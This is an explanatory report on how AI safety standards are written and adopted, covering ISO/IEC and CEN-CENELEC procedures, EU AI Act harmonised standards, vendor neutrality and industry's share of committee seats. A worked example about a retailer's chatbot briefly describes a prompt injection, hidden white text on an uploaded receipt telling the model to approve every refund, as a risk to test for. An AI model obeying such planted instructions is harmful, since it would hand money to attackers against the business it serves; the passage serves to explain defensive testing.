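# Industry influence on AI safety standards and their adoption across sectors

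## What AI safety standards are and who writes them

An AI safety standard is an agreed document that sets requirements or recommendations for building, testing or running AI systems so that they cause less harm. Nobody has to follow one unless a law, a contract or a buyer makes it count. Governments lean on them heavily all the same. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, observe that almost every government attempt to regulate AI so far has turned to standards organisations outside government, because legislatures struggle to translate legal duties into engineering terms. AI companies employ people who can do that translation, and many of the people who draft the standards work for them. (Clark himself works for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.)

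### Kinds of standard

Standards bodies define "standard" more narrowly than people do in everyday usage. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body HZN, defines it as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". This excludes a company's own safety policy. It also excludes codes of practice and regulations, which HZN groups with standards under the wider term "normative document". People who work on AI policy often use the word for all of these, and Fort (2024) warns in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that they often mean different things by it.

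A management-system standard concerns how an organisation runs its processes. For example, the European standard EN 18286, published in July 2026, covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, life-cycle control and documentation among its subjects. An auditor checks whether the firm has the right procedures and whether staff follow them. This does not establish how well a particular model performs, so a firm with good procedures could in principle still sell a poor product.

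A test method specifies how to measure a property so that two laboratories examining the same system get comparable results. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards, has published work on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which is roughly how well a network's output holds up when its input changes. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are similar. A test method need not include a pass mark, and whoever sets the mark later, whether a regulator, a customer or the developer, makes much of the safety decision. In 2024, Fort listed measurement and testing among the areas where standards bodies had the most work left.

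A technical specification describes what the system itself must have or do. For example, the draft European standard in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* (2026) deals with logging, the records that an AI system keeps of its own operation. ("prEN" marks a European draft.) ISO and IEC also use "Technical Specification" as a label for documents that a committee can issue when the market needs a text before a full standard is ready.

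Fort's classification, which she takes from Ostmann and Thomas, also includes terminology standards. These matter because definitions determine what a requirement covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, does not meet the quality-management duty in the EU's AI Act because the two differ in their goals and definitions. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286.

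### Kinds of author

Formal standards bodies are the oldest kind of standards writer. ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are national bodies, each with an equal vote. A company cannot vote in SC 42, their joint AI committee, but its employees can join the national "mirror committee" that decides how their country votes, and can serve as experts in the groups that draft the text. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, was set up in 2021 and has a Danish secretariat. CEN-CENELEC says the committee adopts some of SC 42's standards and writes its own where European law or society needs something different. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, also writes AI standards, although Fort doubts that it is truly international because its participants are disproportionately based in the United States.

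Money influences all of these bodies. ISO and IEC earn royalties from selling their standards, so most of the texts are behind a paywall, and outsiders who want to criticise a requirement often have to buy the standard first. Taking part also takes time. The Commission reports that StandICT, which it funds, has channelled more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, or about €7,800 each. That would cover little of the salary an employer pays an expert over a project that lasts years.

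Government agencies also write documents that firms treat as standards. In the United States the main author is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST has also written a plan for international work on AI standards. According to Fort's summary of the plan, shared testing practices and incident response plans are ready for standardisation, while methods for interpreting models need more basic science.

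Industry consortia are groups of companies that agree on documents among themselves. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Single companies also publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out the dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and the precautions it promises to take if it finds them. No national body votes on these frameworks, and each company can rewrite its own alone. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) concedes that private standards can be perfectly valid for their purpose but points out that the groups writing them do not work under the same disciplines. ISO has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells competing standards, but the procedural difference is real, as the rules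 for formal standards show.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the 21st edition of their joint *Directives*, the first to put both organisations under one set of rules. Other bodies' procedures differ in detail, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds that they all follow the same broad stages.

Work on a standard begins with a proposal from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, certain partner organisations, or the management of ISO or IEC. Individual companies cannot make proposals, so a firm with an idea has to persuade one of these to propose it. The proposer names a project leader and must make every effort to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline. A text therefore often exists before the committee has agreed to the project, and whoever wrote it has chosen the structure and vocabulary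 that everyone else will amend.

The committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up for an active role, then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. Approval requires two-thirds of the votes, and in a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts. Abstentions and votes against without a written reason do not count, and the secretariat may not judge whether a reason is any good. If 18 countries vote yes, six vote no with reasons, four vote no without reasons, and two abstain, the count is 18 out of 24, or 75%, and the project goes ahead. If those four had given reasons, the count would have been 18 out of 28, or 64%, and the proposal would have failed.

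A working group of the nominated experts then prepares the draft. ISO describes them as independent and not speaking for their countries. The project leader runs the work, and an editor from the group may maintain the text but must follow the group's instructions when changing it. Both must set aside any national position. The clauses that define these two roles contain no similar instruction about an employer's interests, which is a notable gap in a field where the employer may have the most at stake.

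When the experts agree, the draft goes to the whole committee for national comments. The comment period is eight weeks by default and 16 at most. The committee must respond to every comment, and if two participating countries object to the secretariat's plan for the next step, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. ISO and IEC treat this stage as the main opportunity for countries to change the technical content, though the chair can skip it if the experts already agree.

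Two more ballots follow, among all ISO's member countries. According to ISO's public guide, the first lasts three months, during which national bodies also collect comments from interested parties at home, and the second is a two-month yes-or-no vote. (The guide predates the 2026 rules, which require more than the simple majority it mentions to approve a proposal.) A draft passes each ballot if two-thirds of participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO then publishes the standard. The ballots and the comment period alone take about ten months. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

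In Europe, a harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission. After CEN and CENELEC finish the text, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. During drafting, Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as non-voting observers. Seven had registered when the Commission answered an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They advise on the law and flag problems early, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission also told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity, and that it has no power to interfere with the technical content so long as the text meets the legal requirements.

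These processes all rely on consensus, which, under an earlier edition of the ISO/IEC rules, "requires the resolution of substantial objections". The voting thresholds show that this does not mean unanimity, but it demands more than a majority because a group is supposed to deal with serious objections before it moves on. In practice, this probably favours whoever can send a well-prepared person to every meeting. A participant who keeps objecting with good technical arguments can delay or soften a clause, while an organisation that only sees the draft at the comment stage has to undo something the experts have already settled. This is an inference from the rules and does not show that any particular company has used them that way.

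Reaching consensus is also slow. CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the Commission later moved to August 2026. The JTC 21 secretariat attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the subject, the time consensus takes and the many experts new to drafting, in slides that appear in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

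### How a voluntary document gains force

The most direct way is citation in law. Under the EU's presumption of conformity, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the law presumes that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, as far as the standard covers those requirements. Providers may comply in other ways, but if they follow the standard, the Commission explains, the burden of proof shifts to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to get this status. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption covers Article 17, on quality management. It does not cover other requirements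 such as accuracy and human oversight, for which standards are still being developed.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from liability if it follows a named standard or framework. The presumption of conformity concerns whether a product satisfies one particular law, whereas a safe harbour usually helps a firm when a regulator or claimant takes action against it after something has gone wrong. Some statutes give the firm a complete defence, while others treat compliance only as evidence of reasonable care. A legislature that names NIST's framework in such a rule gives firms a strong reason to adopt it without requiring them to, and a reason to care how demanding it is.

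Buyers can achieve much the same thing by contract. A hospital, bank or ministry can require in its tender that an AI supplier follow a given standard, and any supplier that wants the business must then comply. The requirement often passes down the supply chain, because a software firm that has promised its customer to meet the standard will ask its own model or cloud provider for evidence. Without any legislation, the largest buyers can make an optional standard a normal condition of entering a market. The purchasing department then chooses the standard, and it may have little except reputation by which to compare standards.

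All three routes require someone to check whether a product or organisation meets the standard, which is called conformity assessment. The firm itself or an outside body can do this. Certification is the stricter form, in which an independent body does the check and issues a certificate. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone; separate companies do that for a fee, which the firm under examination normally pays. The value of a certificate depends on the kind of standard behind it. A certificate for a management system covers a company's procedures during the audit period and does not show that the company's AI is safe.

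### The two questions

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and asked for the affiliations of the experts involved to be made public. The Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing them. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). However, JTC 21 has a task group for bringing in new participants, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists the European consumer body ANEC as a contributor to EN 18286 from the beginning.

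Hadfield and Clark think that many of the choices made in writing standards are value judgments that public bodies ought to make, and they call heavy reliance on industry a democratic deficit. Whether industry involvement weakens the standards is a separate, empirical question. An attendance list is not enough to settle it, since a company's engineer may argue for a strict requirement that the company already meets and its rivals do not. Comparing successive drafts with companies' comments on them would provide better evidence.

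The other question is whether perceived neutrality changes who adopts a standard. A vendor-neutral standard is one that any supplier can meet and no supplier controls. Perceived neutrality is the belief that a standard is vendor-neutral. Firms and regulators can believe this about a standard that one supplier largely wrote, or doubt it about one that nobody dominated.

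## What makes a standard vendor-neutral

A standard is vendor-neutral if any supplier can meet it and no supplier controls it. It can satisfy either condition without the other. Proving compliance to a buyer or regulator raises a further problem, because whoever does the checking may depend on the firm being examined.

### Text, control and assessment

The text of a standard is vendor-neutral if any supplier's product can meet it without a proprietary tool, data set or interface. Suppose a standard required chatbot operators to keep records of conversations for six months and to export them in an openly documented file format. Any competent supplier could do that. If operators instead had to send the records to one company's monitoring service, that company's rivals could comply only by becoming its customers. A standard can have this effect without naming the company if it contains a definition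 that fits only one product.

Neutral control means no supplier can decide the content, either now or at the next revision. Revisions matter because firms build products around a standard and then have to adapt when it changes. A company that owns a specification can publish a version that everyone can meet today and rewrite it next year to suit its own new product.

Assessment is neutral if whoever checks compliance does not depend on the firm being checked. The dependence may come from ownership, employment, or the assessment fee alone.

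A company might publish a set of test questions for chatbots, with the scoring rule, and let anyone use them for free. The text would be neutral, but the company would still control it. Conversely, a committee of 30 countries with equal votes might adopt a test for harmful output that only one supplier's software can score, so every other supplier would need a licence. ISO/IEC 42001 does well on text, since any organisation can follow it, and on control, since national bodies vote on it. It does less well on assessment, because firms pay their own certifiers.

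The neutrality of a standard's text is also a matter of degree, since a requirement that everyone can meet may be cheap for one firm and very expensive for another. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, point out that firms pay to find out what a requirement is, to meet it, and to prove that they meet it. Small firms tend to feel these costs more. A supplier can therefore gain from a requirement that contains nothing proprietary if its own product already conforms.

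According to the European Commission, the copyright rules of CEN and CENELEC require experts to assign the right to exploit their contributions to the two bodies, but the original owner may keep using its own material as long as this does not harm the common work. A company could therefore offer its internal procedure as draft text, see the committee adopt it, and keep working as before. Its rivals could adopt the procedure too, but they would have to change their own.

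### What the formal rules cover

The most widely cited rules come from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires governments to base their technical regulations on "relevant international standards", unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. It does not identify the relevant standards. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement tried to address this by adopting six principles for how standards bodies should work.

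McDaniels and colleagues, who wrote as WTO staff, explain each principle. Transparency means that a body publishes its work programme and drafts and gives interested parties a chance to comment. Openness means that all members can take part without discrimination at every stage, including when the body sets its policy. The principle of impartiality and consensus comes closest to vendor neutrality because it requires that a standard not favour any country or supplier, or any group of them, and that participants have an equitable chance to contribute. Impartiality also applies to fees, access to information, the consideration of views and later revisions.

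The principle of effectiveness and relevance applies to a standard's content, which should reflect current science, leave room for innovation and not give preference to characteristics found in only one country or region. Standards should also specify the performance a product must achieve rather than its design. The two remaining principles are coherence, which means that standards bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work, and the development dimension, which means that they should take into account the obstacles developing countries face in taking part.

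The WTO principles deal with control and, more briefly, with text. None of the six covers who tests a product or certifies a firm. Enforcement is also weak. Governments agreed on the principles, but the principles apply to standards bodies, and bodies such as ISO, IEC and IEEE declare their own compliance. McDaniels and colleagues note that the WTO committee has no role in monitoring this compliance.

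The principles carry some legal weight. The WTO's Appellate Body referred to them in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over tuna marketing. About a quarter of the 260 regional trade agreements in the WTO staff's sample commit the parties to the principles, which makes the principles directly applicable between those countries. During the Doha Round of trade talks, some governments wanted to go further and name the bodies whose standards count as international. Others objected that this would endorse everything such a body published without anyone reviewing the content. I think they had a point, because a fair procedure makes a fair text more likely but cannot guarantee one.

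The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, sets a more specific, numerical benchmark for balance in its Essential Requirements. No single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a body that votes on safety-related standards, or a majority on other bodies. A safety body with 18 voting members could therefore seat at most six producers. If approval takes two-thirds and everyone votes, those six could not pass or block a text by themselves.

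Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, report that most technical standards bodies have adopted "due process" policies that include openness and balance of interests. But it is hard to decide which interests to balance. A large technology company both sells AI and uses it, and a consultant may count as an independent expert while earning most of their income from AI developers.

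How a committee's members are categorised can affect whether it looks balanced, as a dispute at IEEE shows. In 2015 IEEE revised its patent policy, and critics called both the policy and the way IEEE adopted it unbalanced. According to *Balance and Standardization*, the critics thought the outcome hurt "patent-centric" firms, as opposed to firms that earn their money from selling standardised products. Counting industry against everyone else would put both kinds of firm in the same group. The US Justice Department took an interest in the dispute, and in 2018 it also urged ANSI to have "balanced representation in its decisional bodies". AI has a similar division between companies that develop models and companies that deploy them, and a committee full of deployers might write quite different requirements from a committee full of developers.

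The ANSI benchmark applies to votes, so it does not determine who writes the first draft, whether the finished text is neutral, or who later checks compliance. It also does not bind SC 42, where countries hold the votes.

The European Union relies on participation duties instead of quotas. Regulation 1025/2012 requires CEN, CENELEC and their telecoms counterpart ETSI to facilitate participation by stakeholders such as small firms and consumer groups, and to report on this to the Commission each year. For the AI standards, the Commission also wants a report every six months. The EU funds four organisations to take part in standardisation across all fields. The Commission puts their average yearly grants at €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation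 (ETUC).

This has led to some real influence. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ECOS, however, seems mostly to monitor the AI work from a distance. The Commission acknowledges that all four still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

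A duty to facilitate participation does not limit anyone's share of the seats. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules on balanced composition like those that govern the Commission's own expert groups. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the balance, because JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. After a harmonised standard is published, EU governments or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. This might not help against a standard that satisfies the AI Act but happens to suit one supplier.

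### One chatbot, four kinds of guidance

Suppose an online retailer's customer-service chatbot runs on a model from an outside developer. Customers can upload documents, and the chatbot can issue small refunds. A business partner asks the retailer to show that it has tested the chatbot for harmful output, such as abusive replies or dangerous advice, and for prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. For example, an attacker might upload a receipt with white text on a white background that tells the model to approve every refund.

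NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would give the retailer a way to organise this work. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the framework's four functions. To "govern", the retailer settles its risk tolerance and builds the framework into company policy. To "map", it gathers information about possible risks from the people involved. To "measure", it picks methods and tools for assessing those risks and documents the results. To "manage", it allocates resources to the risks. NIST's qualities of trustworthy AI include security against malicious attacks, which covers the doctored receipt in general terms. But the framework doesn't set a minimum number of attacks to try or a maximum number that may succeed, so the retailer decides both.

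If the retailer chose ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor would review its procedures to see whether it assessed the chatbot's risks, made somebody responsible for them, and fixed the problems it found. The auditor would not normally attack the chatbot. A retailer with a modest testing plan could get the certificate if it followed the plan.

AILuminate, by contrast, is a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academic researchers. In the version released in December 2024, testers give a model a large number of hazardous prompts, software judges whether each reply is safe, and the model receives a grade. The partner can compare grades between models, but they reflect the safety of the developer's model much more than that of the retailer's chatbot, which has its own instructions and can issue refunds. That version also doesn't test for hidden commands in an uploaded receipt.

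Model developers also advise their customers directly, and some sell or give away safety tools. OpenAI, for example, offers a moderation service that flags harmful text. Suppose the developer of the retailer's model recommends passing every message through the developer's own filter, trying a list of known attacks, and having an employee approve refunds. This advice is the most practical of the four for the retailer because it comes from people who know the model, but the developer alone decides what it contains.

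The table applies the three tests to each. The last row covers the imagined developer just described. The judgments in the other rows are interpretations of how each document works, not findings from a formal audit.

| Guidance | What the retailer could show its partner | Neutral text | Neutral control | Neutral assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Its own record of the risks it found, the tests it chose and the results | Yes | Mostly: a government agency decides, with advice from industry | No: the retailer checks itself unless it hires someone |
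| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate covering its procedures | Yes | Mostly: national bodies vote, but company staff help to draft | Partly: an outside body checks, and the retailer normally pays it |
| MLCommons AILuminate | A grade for how safely the underlying model replies to hazardous prompts | Mostly: any chat model can take the test, but MLCommons chooses the hazards and the scoring | Partly: no single supplier decides, but suppliers belong to the consortium | Partly: MLCommons does the grading, sometimes of its own members' models |
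| The developer's own guidance | Logs from the recommended filter and attack list | No, if it depends on the developer's filter | No | No |

The partner would probably learn most about the refund attack from the developer's guidance, which fails all three tests. It would learn a lot about the retailer's diligence from NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, which have the most neutral text, but rather little about whether the attack works. The retailer could fill this gap by following either document and hiring an independent security firm to attack the chatbot. Most of the useful evidence would then come from the firm's choice of attacks, which neither document determines. The cloud provider, not the retailer, may also be responsible for some of the safeguards, so the partner may need evidence from more than one company.

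### Generality and verifiability

The pattern in the table comes from a trade-off between vendor neutrality and ease of auditing that is hard to avoid. If a standard requires firms to "test for prompt injection at appropriate intervals", every supplier can accept it, whatever its technology, but an auditor can hardly ever find that a firm has broken it. If the standard instead specifies 1,000 particular attacks, the software for running them and a maximum success rate of 1%, an auditor could check compliance in an afternoon, but a supplier that already uses those attacks and that software would start well ahead.

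Some simple statistics show how much the general wording leaves open. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent, the chance that none of n attacks succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that a clean result leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A retailer that tries 20 attacks and sees none succeed can only rule out a true success rate above about 14%. With 1,000 attacks, the figure falls to about 0.3%. Both retailers tested at intervals they thought appropriate, and both can truthfully report that no attack got through. (Real attackers also adapt to defences, so even the larger test may be too optimistic.)

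European law pushes drafters towards precision. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards includes criteria that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification. When officials reviewed the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025, the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems they found. The Commission does not say whether the drafts had too little detail or too much, but given the checklist, too little seems more likely.

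Under the checklist, requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of its supplier. This should help small suppliers, which may have a good product but no compliance department. A quality-management standard cannot easily meet this condition because its subject is the organisation. Precise requirements do not always favour large incumbents, because a small supplier can point to a pass on a clear test, whereas buyers may rely on reputation when the wording is vague.

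The usual way to make a standard both vendor-neutral and verifiable is to specify performance rather than design, as the WTO prefers. Drafters would set a maximum success rate for attacks instead of requiring a particular filter, and let each supplier decide how to meet it. This works well when people agree on how to measure the result, as they do for the strength of a cable, but they disagree on how to measure a chatbot's resistance to attack. Someone has to choose the attacks and the test languages and decide which replies count as harmful, and a supplier whose model was trained against similar prompts will score better for that reason alone.

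Such choices also involve values, which makes wide agreement harder. Fort compares three groupings of countries that might write standards for the most capable AI models. She suggests that safety thresholds suit a group of like-minded countries, because thresholds reflect a shared appetite for risk, and thinks incident response plans could win agreement between the United States and China. She rates a globally inclusive body high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed of response. If she is right, the bodies with the strongest claim to neutral control are the least able to write precise tests.

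Fort notes that ISO and IEC typically revise their standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner. A fixed list of attacks in a standard would be out of date long before then, and developers could train their models to pass it. Drafters can instead keep the standard general and refer to a separate test set that someone updates more often. But whoever maintains the test set then decides in practice what the standard requires, and the committee's balance rules need not apply to them.

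## Who sits on the standards committees

A company takes part in JTC 21 by joining a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, because it cannot join the committee in its own name. Four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment can take part directly, but they have no vote.

### From membership fee to vote

A company pays its national standards body a fee and asks for a place on the mirror committee for AI. That committee sends a delegation to JTC 21's plenary meetings, where delegations make strategic decisions and vote on drafts. Experts also join the five JTC 21 working groups that write the standards, and some of these experts become editors.

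Much of what outsiders know about how companies use this route comes from *Bias baked in*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published in January 2025. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. Because several spoke anonymously and the group campaigns against corporate lobbying, the interviewees' recollections of particular meetings deserve less weight than the membership rules they describe.

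A firm with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, confirmed this to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some sources also suggested that large firms pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the firms have no office.

A cloud company with offices in seven European countries, including Germany, can send someone to the national mirror committee in each, while a software firm with 40 employees and one office, in Germany, can send someone only to the German committee. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty members keep track of the work, regardless of how many are on the membership list. If that is typical, each firm is one of about twenty active members on any committee it joins, but the cloud company can influence seven national positions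 and the software firm only one.

Microsoft gains less when the delegations meet, because the rules require the head of a delegation to present the position agreed at home. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. One JTC 21 expert said that a head of delegation can still have an effect through tone and timing, for example by abstaining in a way that prompts others to object. That may be true, but the effect is hard to verify and much weaker than control of a vote.

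Extra offices probably matter most in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and not for their countries. An anonymous expert described watching people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier had seen experts from one company defend each other's comments while sitting for different countries. At JTC 21 meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so they may mistake one firm's opinion for broad agreement. Because the process relies on consensus, this could affect the text without a vote.

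A firm with more experts has more candidates for editor, although having offices in many countries does not in itself make a firm's employee an editor. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards on JTC 21's progress list. Six of the editors were company representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

Companies have also hosted or sponsored JTC 21's meetings. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted the February 2024 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin. Hosting gives a company goodwill and contacts but no formal power.

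### The count of 143 members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles. It added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and a few from sources such as conference biographies. This produced 143 names, which it sorted by type of employer. For three countries, it could use the membership lists that national bodies publish.

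| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 54 from companies (38%); 78 with consultants (55%) | 23, including think tanks (16%) | 13 (9%) |
| France (AFNOR) | – | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 (2%) |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 (58%) | – | – |

The national figures are more reliable because they come from official lists. A quarter of the British committee's members came from large corporations or multinationals, including Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. The Dutch list included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil-society organisations. But the figures cover only three of CEN's 34 member countries, and the other 31 may differ.

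ANSI's rule for safety standards does not bind CEN, but it would limit any single interest category to 47 of the 143 seats. Companies had 54. Companies and consultants together had 78, which would also exceed ANSI's limit of half the seats on other committees. However, countries hold the votes in JTC 21, and if the 54 were split evenly between firms that sell AI and firms that buy it, each category would have 27 seats, well under a third.

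The headcount is stronger evidence that industry is the largest group than that a few technology giants dominate. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American corporations, and civil society had as many. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, or under 3% of the total. Huawei was the only Chinese company Corporate Europe Observatory found. The case that the giants dominate therefore rests on interviewees' descriptions of their staff as better resourced, more experienced and more active than other members.

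Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete. The European Commission, which could see the register of members, put the number at more than 200. The organisation also could not confirm every person's membership, although several sources told it the list seemed accurate. The four employer groups account for 114 of the people listed, and the other 29 may be staff of standards bodies or public officials.

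If the committee had exactly 200 members and all 143 names were correct, the industry share including consultants could range from 39%, if none of the other 57 members worked for companies or consultancies, to 68%, if all of them did. The LinkedIn count therefore doesn't establish whether industry holds a majority.

### The questionnaire that found the opposite

In February 2026, however, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025, which asked about nationality, gender and the interests people represented.

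This contrasts sharply with January 2025, when the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The questionnaire was launched only two months later, so a difference in method seems a likelier explanation than a change in membership. The Commission had no official statistics in January 2025, and it told the Ombudsman a year later that it still had none.

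The treatment of consultants could account for much of the gap. If self-employed consultants could tick "independent" on the questionnaire, people whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with industry would have been counted as independent. On Corporate Europe Observatory's own list, 89 of the 143 people (62%) did not work directly for a company. Either side could therefore have a majority, depending on how the consultants and the 29 unclassified people are counted. Whether the questionnaire counted consultants this way is not public.

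Both counts also depend on who chose to disclose information about themselves. A consultant has a commercial reason to advertise a seat on JTC 21, whereas an official from a small ministry may never mention having one. Such a bias seems quite plausible, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect it. The questionnaire may lean the other way, because a trade unionist chairs the task group that ran it and people who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on a members-only platform, so outsiders cannot check the response rate or the categories.

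Neither count measures who writes the standards. The national committee officer who thought twenty members kept track also thought that at most five people write a standard. If four of those five worked for companies, the text could reflect industry's preferences even on a committee with a civil-society majority. Civil-society experts could also have a large influence on a committee with an industry majority, since they told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were very active in the working groups and were making a difference.

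ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists time commitments and experience in standardisation among the questionnaire's subjects. A breakdown of hours by type of employer would measure influence better than either headcount. Because neither the LinkedIn list nor the questionnaire is a verified membership list, the safest conclusion is that industry is probably the largest single group, by an unknown margin.

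### The case for industry's seats

The European Commission defends a central role for industry on the grounds that drafting takes technical expertise that industry has and that private firms are the main users of harmonised standards.

Some evidence supports the first argument. ETUC reported that, at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the long delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. A rule excluding company engineers would have made that shortage worse. But the shortage is also a reason to pay for more engineers from universities and non-profits, and it does not justify keeping the company engineers anonymous to the public.

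The Commission also notes that Small Business Standards convenes the working group behind EN 18286 and the risk-management standard. Convenors matter because they judge when a group has reached consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory makes this point about company employees who convene groups in SC 42, and it applies equally to a small-business body in JTC 21. So a group that no technology giant led produced the first AI Act standard that the EU cited. But small firms are also part of industry, and many sell AI. Their leadership is a check on the largest suppliers but does little for patients, workers or job applicants.

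Civil society is better represented than these figures might suggest. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen plenary. Besides the union, consumer and small-business bodies, ETUC lists Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, the children's rights group 5Rights, and the AI-auditing non-profit ForHumanity. The European Commission says that experts from such organisations are clearly more numerous than for other product-safety laws. That comparison sets a low standard, because those laws seldom dealt with discrimination or other fundamental rights.

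Representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended the Copenhagen meeting as members of their national delegations. Companies take part in the same way. Membership gives a non-profit a say in how a country votes, but a non-profit with staff in only one country cannot join the delegations of seven.

### The international committee

Far less is known about SC 42. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and that its working group convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. The group's sources described participation at this level as almost exclusively Big Tech, but Corporate Europe Observatory had no membership count to check this against. The most recent figures it found for ISO as a whole came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made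 up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%.

These figures are too old to show who writes AI standards now, and a committee's chair does not decide its votes. It seems clearer that civil society finds SC 42 harder to enter than JTC 21. The four EU-funded organisations have no automatic place on SC 42, and Dornier pointed out that they would have to double their resources to take part. Many company experts, by contrast, work on both committees. This matters in Europe because JTC 21 adopts some of SC 42's texts, and civil-society groups see those texts only after others have settled them. The European Commission replies that European experts were strongly involved in developing some of the international standards, with European law in mind.

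### What civil society gets

The Commission grants the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year across all fields. CEN's 2025 report to the Commission gives a rough comparison by counting how many committees, working groups and other bodies each organisation took part in during the year.

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | CEN bodies in 2025 | Grant per body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
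| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | 212 | About €7,800 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 215 | About €6,400 |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | 236 | About €3,500 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 | About €6,300 |

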